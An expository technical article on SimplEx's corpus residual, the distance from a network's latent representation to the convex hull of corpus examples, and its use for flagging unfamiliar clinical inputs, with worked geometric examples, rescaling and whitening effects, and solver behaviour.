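# Flagging unfamiliar inputs by their distance from the convex hull of training representations

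## Latent representations, example-based explanation and unfamiliar inputs

The corpus residual measures how poorly a set of known examples accounts for a new input to a neural network. The network turns every input, such as a patient's record or a photograph, into a list of numbers. The residual is the distance between the new input's list and the closest weighted average of the examples' lists, so it is zero when some weighted average reproduces the new list exactly. Crabbé, Qian, Imrie and van der Schaar proposed the residual in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (NeurIPS 2021) as part of SimplEx, a method that explains a network's predictions using examples. They advised doctors to be more sceptical of a prediction when the residual is large, because the network is then extrapolating.

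### A confident prediction for an unfamiliar patient

Suppose that a British hospital adopts a model that estimates whether a man with prostate cancer will die of it, and that the model was trained only on American patients. Crabbé and colleagues tried this transfer with real records. The model takes in the man's age, the level of prostate-specific antigen in his blood, his other illnesses, his treatment, and the stage and grade of the tumour. It returns two probabilities that sum to one, one for death from the cancer and one for any other outcome. If a patient's combination of age, antigen level and stage matches nobody in the American records, the model still returns both probabilities, and one of them may well be 0.97, because it has no way to withhold a prediction.

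Some models remain accurate when used in another country. *Comparative performance and external validation of the multivariable PREDICT Prostate tool* reports that a British model predicted 25,925 deaths among 69,206 Swedish men, of whom 25,849 died. Other models become much less accurate. In *NeuroPlast*, a skin-cancer classifier trained on images from Vienna fell from 81.7% accuracy to 65.2% on images from Barcelona, and the share of melanomas it detected fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. A patient's country is therefore a poor guide to whether they are unfamiliar to the model, and the doctor needs an assessment of the individual patient.

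A model's own confidence, meaning the highest probability it gives to any answer, can fail completely as a way to flag unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and computes a simple linear function in each. If almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually stays inside one region, where the scores for the different answers grow apart in proportion to the factor. The network's last step, the softmax, converts these scores into probabilities, and the widening gap pushes the highest probability towards 1.

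The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values are bounded. Image classifiers can still have a milder form of the problem. Hein and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits and found that its average confidence was 99% on new digits and 82% on handwritten letters, for which no digit is the right answer.

On hospital data, a network can even be more confident about unfamiliar patients than familiar ones. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) trained networks on the MIMIC-IV dataset to predict deaths in intensive care, then tested them on patients from another dataset, eICU. A plain feed-forward network was more confident about the eICU patient in about 87% of random pairings with a MIMIC-IV patient. A transformer, a more elaborate design, did not show this reversal, but its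 confidence still separated the two groups only weakly.

Doctors could also consult several networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, tested this with eight networks on intensive-care records, after replacing some or all of the entries with random numbers. The ensemble missed fewer than 2% of the patients with altered records. Yet some of the records it missed were almost entirely random, and these should be the easiest to flag.

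### The last hidden layer

Another option is to examine what the network computes one step before its answer. Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The list at a hidden layer, one between the input and the output, is the input's latent representation. In the prostate-cancer model of Crabbé and colleagues, the last hidden layer has 50 numbers for each patient.

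This layer is convenient because the step from it to the output scores is linear. Each score is a sum of the 50 numbers, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient, plus a constant. A weighted average of representations therefore gives the same weighted average of scores. If a man's representation is 30% patient A's and 70% patient B's, his scores are 30% of A's plus 70% of B's. Averaging the ages and antigen levels in two patients' raw records, and running the network on the result, does not generally give the average of their scores. The softmax that turns scores into probabilities is not linear either, so SimplEx works with the scores instead of the final probabilities. Many networks share this layout. In the language models described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the score of each candidate word or word fragment is also a linear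 function of the last hidden layer.

The linear step also discards information, because reducing 50 numbers to two scores leaves at least 48 independent directions in which a representation can move without changing either score. Two patients can therefore receive identical predictions even though their representations are far apart. Distance in the latent space can reveal that an input is unfamiliar when confidence can't, since confidence depends only on the scores. The intensive-care experiment gives some support for using distance. On the same plain network whose confidence tended to be higher for the newcomers, one score based on distance from the training patients identified them almost perfectly.

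### Examples, corpus and hull

An example-based explanation accounts for a prediction by pointing to known cases. If a doctor sees that the model places a new patient between two men she has treated, she can read the three records and judge whether the comparison makes medical sense. The set of known cases is called the corpus. It is often a random sample of the training set, but SimplEx lets the user choose it freely. Crabbé and colleagues used a corpus of 100 patients for one prostate-cancer experiment and 1,000 images for handwritten digits.

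SimplEx describes a new input as a blend of corpus examples, using corpus weights that are non-negative and sum to one. The convex hull of the examples is the set of all such blends. *Dual feature-based and example-based explanation methods* (2024) equivalently defines the hull as the smallest set that contains all the points and the line segment between any two of its members. For three points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the triangle with those points as corners, including its interior.

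To illustrate the hull with an invented example, suppose the latent representation has two numbers instead of 50, and three corpus patients are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). If the risk score is the first number plus twice the second, the three patients score 0, 4 and 8.

| New patient | Closest blend of the corpus | Distance left over | Network's score | Score of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
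| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (4, 4) | (2, 2) | about 2.8 | 12 | 6 |
| (6, 0) | (4, 0) | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The patient at (1, 2) lies inside the triangle. Weighting the three corpus patients by a quarter, a quarter and a half, in order, reproduces his position exactly, and the same weights applied to their scores give his score. The patient at (4, 4) lies outside the triangle, and the nearest point in it is halfway between the second and third corpus patients. Averaging those two patients' scores gives only half the score the network assigns him.

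No blend can score above 8, because an average never exceeds the largest value in it. A representation with a score more extreme than any in the corpus, the kind of score Hein and colleagues' theorem describes, must therefore lie outside the hull. A representation with an ordinary score can also lie outside it, as the patient at (6, 0) does with a score of 6. With 50 numbers per patient, nobody can draw the hull, but a computer can still search for the point in it nearest to a given patient.

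Other methods also treat failure to rebuild an input as a warning. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* compares hospitals' patients with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and uses the size of its error as a score for unfamiliarity. SimplEx is more restrictive than an autoencoder, which can learn any internal representation that works, because it can only blend specific examples. This restriction lets a doctor see which examples it used and in what proportions.

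### Reconstruction and causal influence

Here, a corpus "explains" an input only in the sense that a weighted average of its examples' latent representations reproduces the input's latent representation. This does not show that those examples caused the network's prediction.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, distinguish loss-based from representation-based methods. Loss-based methods estimate the causal effect of a training example, meaning how the network's error on a new input would change if that example had been missing from the training set. Retraining the network once for every example usually takes too much computation, so influence functions, the best-known loss-based technique, estimate the change from how the error responds to small adjustments of the network's parameters. Representation-based methods, including SimplEx, compare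 the representations computed by the trained network without considering how each example affected its training.

The two approaches can give different answers. In the transatlantic example, a British doctor may explain the American model's predictions with a corpus of British patients. The model never trained on those patients, so they cannot have influenced it, however well their representations reconstruct a new patient's. An influential example also need not resemble the input. *RelatIF* (2020) found in experiments with image classifiers that influence functions gave the same training image as the most influential for many different test images. Most of these training images were misclassified, and they had strongly affected the parameters during training, which changed predictions across inputs.

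In practice the gap is sometimes smaller. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) compared simple retrieval of similar training texts with influence-based methods on language tasks and found the simple approach fairly competitive. Similarity may therefore be a less computationally demanding substitute for influence, but this needs to be tested for each model and cannot be inferred from the corpus weights. Madsen and colleagues' language model retrieves training texts whose representations resemble its output, but they say this does not show that those texts influenced the output.

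*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) points out that people can take an influential training example either as a related case or as a claim about what would have happened without it. A list of corpus weights can cause the same confusion, and only the first reading is correct for SimplEx. A low residual also doesn't show that the prediction is correct. If the network has wrongly placed a patient near certain examples, the blend of those examples will accurately reproduce the wrong placement.

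### Kinds of shift and measures of detection

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from a different distribution than the training data, such as a handwritten letter given to a network trained on digits. The definition depends on where the input came from, so an OOD input may look ordinary. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained on patients over 70 and treated younger ones as OOD, nearly every detector they tried did little better than chance, perhaps because the two groups overlapped too much.

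In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. For example, a hospital may have older patients, but a man with a given record faces the same risk there as elsewhere. In concept shift, the correct answer changes for the same kind of input, as when men with identical records die more often in one country than in another.

Concept shift and covariate shift can occur together. *Adaption of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center Nomograms* refits an American prostate-cancer model to Sweden, where mortality from the disease is substantially higher. Swedish men with the same findings may fare worse, which is concept shift, and Swedish doctors may also diagnose a different selection of men, which is covariate shift. Concept shift alone doesn't change the residual, which depends only on the input and the corpus. A fixed network computes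 the same representation for the same record even if the man's true risk has changed.

Terminology varies more across papers than these definitions suggest. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for a change in the relation between input and answer, while *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) use it for the arrival of new classes, like the letters among the digits.

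The residual is useful as a warning if it rises on unfamiliar inputs and stays low on ordinary ones. A detector flags an input when the input's score passes a threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. In a test on artificial data, Lindenmeyer and colleagues set the threshold so that 90% of ordinary points fell below it, a false-alarm rate of 10%. For intensive-care patients they accepted a rate of 30%, and their ensemble still missed about a third of the patients whose records they had altered by splicing in entries from other people.

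Hospitals already have experience with frequent alerts. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an external evaluation of a widely used sepsis model, which raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

The AUROC measures detection without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With low confidence as the warning score, Hein and colleagues' digit network reached 0.88 on letters, meaning it was less confident about the letter than about the digit in 88 of 100 random pairs. Still, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same detector missed 37% of the letters. In the intensive-care experiment, the plain network's confidence had an AUROC of 0.13, and the best distance score reached 0.99 on the same patients.

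## The definition of the residual and what it guarantees

Crabbé and colleagues define the residual for any network f = l∘g that works in two stages. The first stage, g, turns an input x into its latent representation h = g(x), a list of d numbers. The second stage, l, is the linear step from h to the output scores, before any softmax. Each score can include a constant, because the corpus weights sum to one and a weighted average of scores therefore contains that constant exactly once.

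Crabbé, Qian and colleagues (2021) list the layers of the prostate-cancer network in their *Supplementary Material*. The network takes 26 numbers per patient, passes them through a layer of 200 ReLU units and then a layer of 50, and ends with a linear step that produces two scores. The map from the input to the 50 numbers is g, and the final linear step is l.

### The nearest blend

Let the corpus contain n examples with latent representations c₁, …, cₙ. The corpus hull is the set of all blends

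w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ, where no weight is negative and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1.

Projecting h onto the hull means finding the blend closest to it, written ĥ. The corpus residual is the distance that remains:

r(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖ = the smallest value of ‖h − z‖ over all points z in the corpus hull.

The double bars stand for length. The definition allows any measure of length, but SimplEx and the examples below use Euclidean length. With this measure, exactly one point of the hull is nearest to h. If two points were equally close, the point halfway between them would also belong to the hull and would be closer to h.

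Suppose three corpus patients have representations of two numbers each: A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (0, 3). A new patient, P, is at (4, 3). The nearest side of the triangle runs from B to C, along the line 3h₁ + 4h₂ = 12. The perpendicular from P meets it at (2.56, 1.08), which is 0.64 of B plus 0.36 of C, with no weight on A. The vector from that point to P is (1.44, 1.92), and its length, the residual, is 2.4.

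Economists use the same projection in a method called synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened to a state or country without some policy. The method builds a weighted average of places that did not adopt the policy and uses it as the comparison. Abadie and Shang (2026), in *Synthetic Control*, give a standard test for whether a candidate ĥ really is the nearest point. The leftover vector must make an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from ĥ to any other point z in the hull:

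(h − ĥ) · (z − ĥ) ≤ 0,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Checking the corpus examples is enough, since every other point of the hull is a blend of them. For P, the products are −5.76 for A and 0 for both B and C, so (2.56, 1.08) passes.

The test also shows that the residual is a gap between scores. Dividing P's leftover vector by its length gives the coefficients of a linear score, 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. P scores 4.8 and no corpus patient scores above 2.4, a gap of 2.4, which is the residual. More generally, any input with a residual of r scores at least r higher than every corpus example on some linear score whose coefficient vector has length 1. The input is an extrapolation in at least that direction, although the network's outputs may depend on entirely different directions.

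### The output bound

If the residual is small, the blend's scores must be close to the network's. Crabbé and colleagues prove this in one line:

‖l(h) − l(ĥ)‖ = ‖l(h − ĥ)‖ ≤ ‖l‖ · ‖h − ĥ‖ = ‖l‖ · r(h).

The first step holds because l is linear, and any constants cancel. The second uses the operator norm ‖l‖, which is the largest factor by which l can stretch a vector. The third follows from the definition of the residual. For a network with a single score, ‖l‖ is the length of the coefficient vector.

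How close the error comes to the bound depends on the direction of the leftover vector. The table gives three possible outputs for patient P, whose residual is 2.4 in every row.

| Output | Score of P | Score of the blend | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ + h₂ | 7 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.39 |
| 3h₁ + 4h₂ | 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4h₁ − 3h₂ | 7 | 7 | 0 | 12 |

The output 3h₁ + 4h₂ rises fastest in the direction of the leftover vector, so the error reaches the bound. The blend reproduces P's score exactly for the output 4h₁ − 3h₂, which does not change in that direction. A large residual can therefore leave the output unchanged. In the prostate-cancer network, a residual along any of the 48 or more directions that do not affect either score would have this result.

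When the output is 4h₁ − 3h₂, whether a warning about P would be a false alarm depends on what the doctor wants to know. If she only wants to know whether the corpus patients account for the score, it would be a false alarm, because they do. If she wants to know whether the network was trained on patients like P, the matching score is little help, because the output doesn't depend on the direction in which P is unusual.

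The bound is more useful as a lower limit on the residual. Dividing both sides by ‖l‖ shows that the residual is at least the score error divided by ‖l‖. If no blend of the corpus comes close to an input's scores, the residual must be large, and the bound gives its minimum size. With the output h₁ + h₂, P's score error of 3.36 alone implies a residual of at least 2.38.

A version of the bound also holds for probabilities. When there are two possible answers, the softmax depends only on the gap between their scores, and a change in the gap moves the probability by at most a quarter as much. The gap changes by at most √2 times the length of the score error, so the probability computed from the blend's scores differs from the network's by at most about 0.35 · ‖l‖ · r(h). If ‖l‖ is 2 and the residual is 0.1, the two probabilities are within about 0.07 of each other, though both could be far from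 the patient's true risk.

In experiments on prostate cancer and handwritten digits, Crabbé and colleagues generally found the latent representation harder to approximate than the output, after allowing for how much each varies between inputs. One would expect this if much of the leftover vector lies in directions that hardly affect the scores.

### When the weights are unique

There is only one nearest point, but several sets of weights may produce it. Crabbé and colleagues show this with three corpus examples, the third halfway between the other two (c₃ = ½c₁ + ½c₂). The point ¾c₁ + ¼c₂ then also equals ½c₁ + ½c₃.

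The same thing happens in the triangle if a fourth corpus patient sits at (2, 1.5), halfway between B and C. The point nearest to P is still (2.56, 1.08), and the residual is still 2.4. But that point can now be written either as 0.64 of B plus 0.36 of C, or as 0.28 of B plus 0.72 of the fourth patient. Any mixture of these two weightings also works. A doctor who sees the first weighting will mainly compare P with B, while one who sees the second will mainly compare P with the fourth patient.

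Affine independence rules this out. An affine combination is a weighted sum whose weights add up to one but may be negative, and a set of examples is affinely independent if none of them is an affine combination of the others. Suppose two different sets of weights, w and v, gave the same point. Subtracting one from the other gives

(w₁ − v₁)c₁ + … + (wₙ − vₙ)cₙ = 0,

where the coefficients add up to zero and at least one of them is not zero. Moving that example to the other side and dividing by its coefficient expresses it as an affine combination of the rest, which contradicts the assumption.

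In d dimensions, at most d + 1 points can be affinely independent, which means three in a plane, or 51 when each representation has 50 numbers. Crabbé and colleagues suggest building an affinely independent corpus by adding examples one at a time and skipping any that is an affine combination of those already chosen. Their own corpora of 100 patients and 1,000 digit images were too large for the guarantee to apply, since the digit network also has 50 numbers per representation.

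For inputs outside the hull, a weaker condition is enough to make the weights unique. Abadie and Shang assume that the examples are in general position, which requires, among other things, that any d + 1 of them be affinely independent. Every point on the boundary of the hull then has only one set of weights, however many examples there are, and the point nearest to an outside input is always on the boundary. For example, adding a patient at (1, 1), inside the triangle, leaves P's weights at 0.64 and 0.36. The patient at (2, 1.5) breaks the condition because it lies on a line with B and C. A ReLU layer can also break it because its units often output exactly zero. If more than d examples have a zero in the same position, they all lie in one hyperplane, so any d + 1 of them are affinely dependent.

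A point inside the hull usually has multiple solutions, as *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (2021) notes for the economic version of the problem. For example, when the corpus contains only A, B and C, a new patient at (1.3, 1.0) has weights of about 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. After the patient at (1, 1) joins the corpus, another exact solution puts 0.12 on B, 0.06 on C and 0.82 on the added patient. Both solutions reproduce the new patient's representation, and therefore the scores, without error.

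Economists have a rule for choosing between such solutions. Abadie and Shang adapt an earlier penalty, the average squared distance from the target to each contributing example, weighted by its contribution, and pick the exact match that minimises it. The penalty is about 5.5 for the even split and 1.4 for the weights that favour the new example, so the rule selects the latter. A doctor would probably also find that explanation more natural, because it rests mostly on one very similar patient. The basic SimplEx objective has no such penalty, so the weights it reports for an input inside the hull can depend on how the optimiser runs, although the residual is zero whichever exact match it finds.

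### Three nested distances

The residual falls between two simpler measures of how far an input is from the corpus. One is the distance to the nearest single example. The other is the distance to the affine hull, the set of all affine combinations of the examples. Every example belongs to the convex hull, and the convex hull is part of the affine hull. Searching a larger set can only turn up something closer, so

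distance to the affine hull ≤ corpus residual ≤ distance to the nearest example.

| New patient | Distance to the affine hull | Corpus residual | Distance to the nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0 | 2.4 | 3 |
| (1.3, 1.0) | 0 | 0 | 1.64 |
| (4.1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All the distances to the affine hull are zero because the affine hull of a triangle's three corners is the whole plane. For example, P equals B + C − A. *Stratifying High Dimensional Data Based on Proximity to the Convex Hull Boundary* (2016) relies on the same fact, that a point outside the convex hull of its neighbours may still be an exact combination of them if at least one weight is negative. A doctor would struggle to interpret a patient with a weight of −1. The affine distance also can't flag unfamiliar inputs once the corpus is large enough. With 51 affinely independent patients, each represented by 50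 numbers, the affine hull fills the latent space and every possible input is at distance zero. Requiring non-negative weights keeps the distance above zero for any input outside the convex hull.

The residual and the nearest-example distance can rank patients in opposite orders. The patient at (1.3, 1.0) has a residual of zero, although his nearest corpus patient, A, is 1.64 away. The patient at (4.1, 0) is only 0.1 from B but lies just outside the triangle, so his residual is higher. The residual gives the better order if ordinary patients occur in the middle of the triangle, because the patient at (1.3, 1.0) is then unremarkable. If the middle is empty, he is unlike anyone in the corpus, but his residual of zero doesn't flag him. The same can happen with real inputs that fall inside the hull.

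### Rescaling hidden units

The distances so far depend on the numbers in h, but the function a network computes does not determine those numbers. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, considers replacing every representation h with Th, where T is an invertible matrix. If the coefficients W of the next linear step are also replaced with WT⁻¹, every output stays the same, because WT⁻¹Th = Wh.

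Applying an invertible linear map T to every representation preserves membership of the hull. If h is a weighted average of corpus representations, then Th is the same weighted average of the transformed ones, and applying T⁻¹ proves the converse. An input with zero residual therefore still has zero residual, and any weights that reproduced the input exactly still do. But T can change lengths and angles, so the size of a non-zero residual and the nearest point in the hull can change.

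How much of this freedom a network has depends on its architecture. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the transformations that different layers allow. Between two linear layers, the representation can be transformed by any invertible matrix. A ReLU layer allows each unit to be rescaled by its own positive factor, a tanh layer allows units to change sign, and both allow units to be reordered. Sign changes and reordering preserve distances, but rescaling can change them. This is a problem for the prostate-cancer network because its last hidden layer consists of ReLU units.

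*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes how to rescale one unit by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. If that number is 10, the unit's value becomes ten times as large for every input, and the next layer cancels the difference exactly.

Applying this to the second unit in the worked example moves C to (0, 30) and P to (4, 30). The table also includes a second new patient, at (7, 0), whose nearest point is always B. The last row is a preview of whitening, a way of standardising the coordinates.

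| Coordinates | Residual of P | P's weights on B and C | Residual of (7, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.40 | 0.64 and 0.36 | 3.00 |
| Second unit multiplied by 10 | 3.96 | 0.02 and 0.98 | 3.00 |
| Whitened | 2.12 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.84 |

The network gives both patients the same scores as before the rescaling, but P is now the more unusual of the two, and his explanation has changed from mostly B to almost entirely C. Because rescaling can change the order of the patients, it can also change the AUROC of the residual as a detector. The output bound still holds, but for a different blend. With the output 4h₁ − 3h₂, the blend matched P's score exactly in the original coordinates but misses it by 15.6 after the rescaling.

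Changing the metric can move the nearest point to anywhere on the outer faces of the hull that are visible from the target. Abadie and Shang prove this for examples in general position and a target outside the hull. For P, the nearest point can be anywhere on the side from B to C. In their study of a Californian tobacco-control programme, the hull had 26,282 faces, of which 3,839 were visible from California. Only 226 of these could be reached by rescaling each variable separately, as a ReLU layer permits.

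Cain measured related effects in trained networks, using the angles between representations. On a small set of digit images, a change of coordinates left every prediction the same but changed which images were neighbours. The lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average overlap of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical lists. In a network trained on photographs, a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another changed the nearest neighbour of about 37% of images.

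Hull membership is guaranteed to survive a change of coordinates only when the change is invertible and linear. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network with one hidden layer can also gain hidden units without changing its function. Copying a unit and splitting its outgoing weight between the copies has the same effect on distances as stretching that coordinate. In the triangle, copying the second unit raises P's residual from 2.4 to 2.9. Adding a unit whose outgoing weight is zero can even move a point outside the hull. Suppose that such a unit outputs 0 for A, B and C but 5 for the patient at (1.3, 1.0), who was inside the hull. His residual is now 5, although the network's output is the same for every input.

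Ordinary training may not produce anything as extreme as these constructions. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the version of a network with the smallest sum of squared weights fixes the inner products between all representations. Those inner products determine every distance, and therefore the residual. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes training towards versions with a small sum of squared weights. Crabbé and colleagues applied a slight weight decay to the prostate-cancer network when they measured how well blends approximate it, but they used none for the version they tested on British patients. That version's training objective therefore did not favour one scaling of its ReLU units over another, although ordinary starting weights probably kept the units on roughly similar scales.

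### Whitening

Whitening removes the dependence on scale by choosing standard coordinates. It transforms the representations so that their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together, becomes the identity matrix. Every direction then has a variance of one. Measuring ordinary distance after whitening is the same as measuring Mahalanobis distance before it:

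‖h − ĥ‖ becomes √((h − ĥ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − ĥ)).

Changing coordinates with an invertible matrix T turns the leftover vector v into Tv and the covariance Σ into TΣTᵀ. Substituting both into the formula cancels every T, so the whitened residual is the same in every coordinate system that T can produce. In the worked example, P's whitened residual is 2.12 and that of the patient at (7, 0) is 1.84, in both the original and the rescaled coordinates. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) notes that multiplying a whitening matrix by any rotation gives another whitening matrix for the same data. Rotations preserve distance, so the choice of whitening matrix does not change the residual.

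Whitening does not correct for added units, which change the number of dimensions and can carry new information. It also gives the two patients a definite order, but that order may not be right. The patient at (7, 0) was more unusual than P in the original coordinates, and whitening reverses this.

There are arguments against whitening the representations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) objects that a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps ignores the scale of each direction, so large and small directions of variation count equally. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports a further argument, that training is not invariant to such maps. If a network has learned to spread its representations widely along the directions that matter for its task, whitening erases that emphasis. In Cain's digit network, the variances in different directions ranged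 from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening would make a step along the narrowest direction count about 49 times as much relative to a step along the widest. This magnification will help reveal unfamiliar inputs if they stand out in directions where ordinary inputs barely vary, but if those directions contain mostly noise, much of the whitened residual will be noise too.

The covariance also has to come from enough examples. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for all of them, its variance is zero and Σ has no inverse. With exactly d + 1 affinely independent examples, Σ has an inverse, but whitening always places the examples at equal distances from one another. The triangle of A, B and C would become equilateral whatever the network had learned about the three patients. With 50 numbers per patient, this would happen to a corpus of 51 patients. Estimating the covariance from the prostate-cancer model's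 35,700 training patients, and using the corpus only to form the hull, avoids the problem.

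## Computing the residual and choosing a threshold

For the triangle, we can find the residual by hand by dropping a perpendicular. With a corpus of 1,000 images and 50 numbers per image, a computer has to search for the weights, and if the search stops too soon, the computed distance will be too large. The score also depends on the choice of corpus. A doctor who sees a residual of 2.4 still needs to know whether that is large.

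### How SimplEx searches for the weights

Crabbé and colleagues give every corpus example a pre-weight, which can be any number, and start all of them at zero. The search then repeats the following steps:

1. A softmax turns the pre-weights into weights that are positive and sum to one.
2. The program blends the corpus representations with these weights and computes the squared distance from the blend to the new input's representation.
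3. Adam, a standard optimiser, adjusts the pre-weights to reduce that squared distance.

When the search ends, the square root of the last squared distance is the reported residual.

The search starts with equal pre-weights, which give equal weights, so its starting point is always the average of the corpus. In the triangle with corpus patients A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (0, 3), that point is (1.33, 1). The new patient P, at (4, 3), is 3.33 away from it, but his true residual is 2.4.

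Write z for the current blend and e = h − z for the current error vector. The squared distance falls fastest when each pre-weight changes in proportion to

2wⱼ e · (cⱼ − z),

which is positive if moving the blend towards example j would bring it closer to the input. At the start, the dot products are −5.56 for A, 5.11 for B and 0.44 for C. Adam divides each adjustment by the recent size of that pre-weight's gradient, so its first step has almost the same length for all three. At the default learning rate of 0.001, which SimplEx uses, A's pre-weight falls by 0.001 and the other two rise by 0.001. This brings the blend only about 0.001 closer to P.

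Later steps are usually no larger than the first, so after 1,000 steps the pre-weights will be roughly between −1 and 1. A will then still have at least 6% of the weight, and the reported distance will be at least 2.55. A large corpus needs more steps. To move 99% of the weight onto five examples out of 1,000, their pre-weights must exceed the rest by about 9.9, which takes about 5,000 steps even if every step goes in the right direction. The published pseudocode has no stopping rule, so users must choose the number of steps.

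Crabbé and colleagues describe the search as a loop for a convex problem. The problem is convex in the weights, because the squared distance is a bowl-shaped function of them and the allowed weights form a convex set. It is not convex in the pre-weights. Every blend stays inside the hull, so the squared distance has an upper limit however far the pre-weights move, and a function with such a limit can be convex only if it is constant.

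Using softmax weights does not create false solutions. At any finite pre-weights all the weights are positive, so the gradient vanishes only if e · (cⱼ − z) is zero for every example, and the blend then passes the test for the nearest point. But softmax weights are never exactly zero, and the nearest point to an input outside the hull usually needs many zero weights. For P, leaving a share a of the weight on A makes the distance at least 2.4 + 2.4a, and since a is always positive, the search can approach 2.4 but cannot reach it.

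Stopping the search early overstates the residual, by different amounts for different inputs. With no steps, the score is the distance to the corpus average. A search that stops after a few hundred steps gives a score between that distance and the residual, and may rank patients differently from either.

An optional penalty limits the explanation to K examples by adding the sizes of all but the K largest weights to the quantity that Adam minimises. The pseudocode applies this penalty to the pre-weights, but a pre-weight of zero is the starting value and doesn't mean a weight of zero. To make the small weights shrink to zero, as Crabbé and colleagues intend, the penalty has to act on the weights after the softmax. Limiting the number of examples can raise the distance but not lower it. With K = 1, the lowest possible score is the distance to the nearest example, which is 3 for P. With K =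 2, the lowest possible score for P is already 2.4. In the prostate-cancer and digit experiments, the accuracy of the blends stopped improving at about K = 5.

### A lower bound on the residual

Any blend gives an upper limit on the residual, because the nearest point is at least as close. The same blend also gives a lower limit. Let g be the largest value of e · (cⱼ − z) over the corpus. Any other point z′ of the hull is a weighted average of corpus points, so e · (z′ − z) is at most g, and

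e · (h − z′) = ‖e‖² − e · (z′ − z) ≥ ‖e‖² − g.

The dot product on the left cannot exceed ‖e‖ · ‖h − z′‖. Dividing by ‖e‖ and taking z′ to be the nearest point gives

r ≥ ‖e‖ − g/‖e‖.

At the uniform start, ‖e‖ is 3.33 and g is 5.11, so P's residual must be between 1.8 and 3.33. In optimisation, g is called the Frank–Wolfe gap. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi (2015), in *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants*, use it as a stopping rule because it is an upper bound on how far any convex objective is from its minimum. Applied to half the squared distance, this general bound gives a lower limit of only 0.94 on the residual here. The limit of 1.8 is tighter because it uses the geometry of distance.

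Computing g takes one pass through the corpus, so a SimplEx user could add it to the existing search and stop once g/‖e‖, the width of the bracket, is small enough. A rough bracket is often enough to decide whether to issue a warning. If the warning threshold were 1.5, the program could flag P before its first step. It could also clear a patient as soon as it found a blend closer than 1.5.

### Other solvers

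The Frank–Wolfe algorithm uses the same dot products to choose its steps. At each step, it finds the example with the largest dot product and moves the blend towards it, stopping where the distance is smallest. Starting from the uniform blend, it moves 63% of the way to B and then turns towards C.

| Frank–Wolfe steps | Distance from P to the blend | Lower bound from this blend | Best bracket so far |
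|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.33 |
| 1 | 2.81 | 1.40 | 1.80 to 2.81 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 2.26 | 2.26 to 2.63 |

The first step improves the blend but worsens the lower bound, so a program should keep the best bound it has found. After that, the steps alternate between B and C, and A's weight shrinks without ever reaching zero. This zigzag is typical when the nearest point is on the boundary of the hull, as it is for every input outside the hull. *Smoothing Algorithms for Computing the Projection onto a Minkowski Sum* (2018) shows that for Gilbert's algorithm, which is Frank–Wolfe applied to this problem, the excess distance after k steps is at most a constant divided by k. *An Affine Invariant Linear Convergence Analysis for Frank-Wolfe Algorithms* (2013) proves that the error shrinks geometrically when the nearest point is in the interior. Plain Frank–Wolfe is therefore slowest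 on inputs outside the hull, which are the most important ones to measure for detection.

Adding "away steps" removes the zigzag. An away step moves the blend directly away from a badly placed example and can remove that example from the blend. From the uniform start, one away step removes A and leaves the blend halfway between B and C, at a distance of 2.5 from P. One ordinary step then reaches the exact answer, (2.56, 1.08). Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi prove that this variant converges geometrically even when the solution is on the boundary. The pairwise variant, which shifts weight directly from one example to another, does too.

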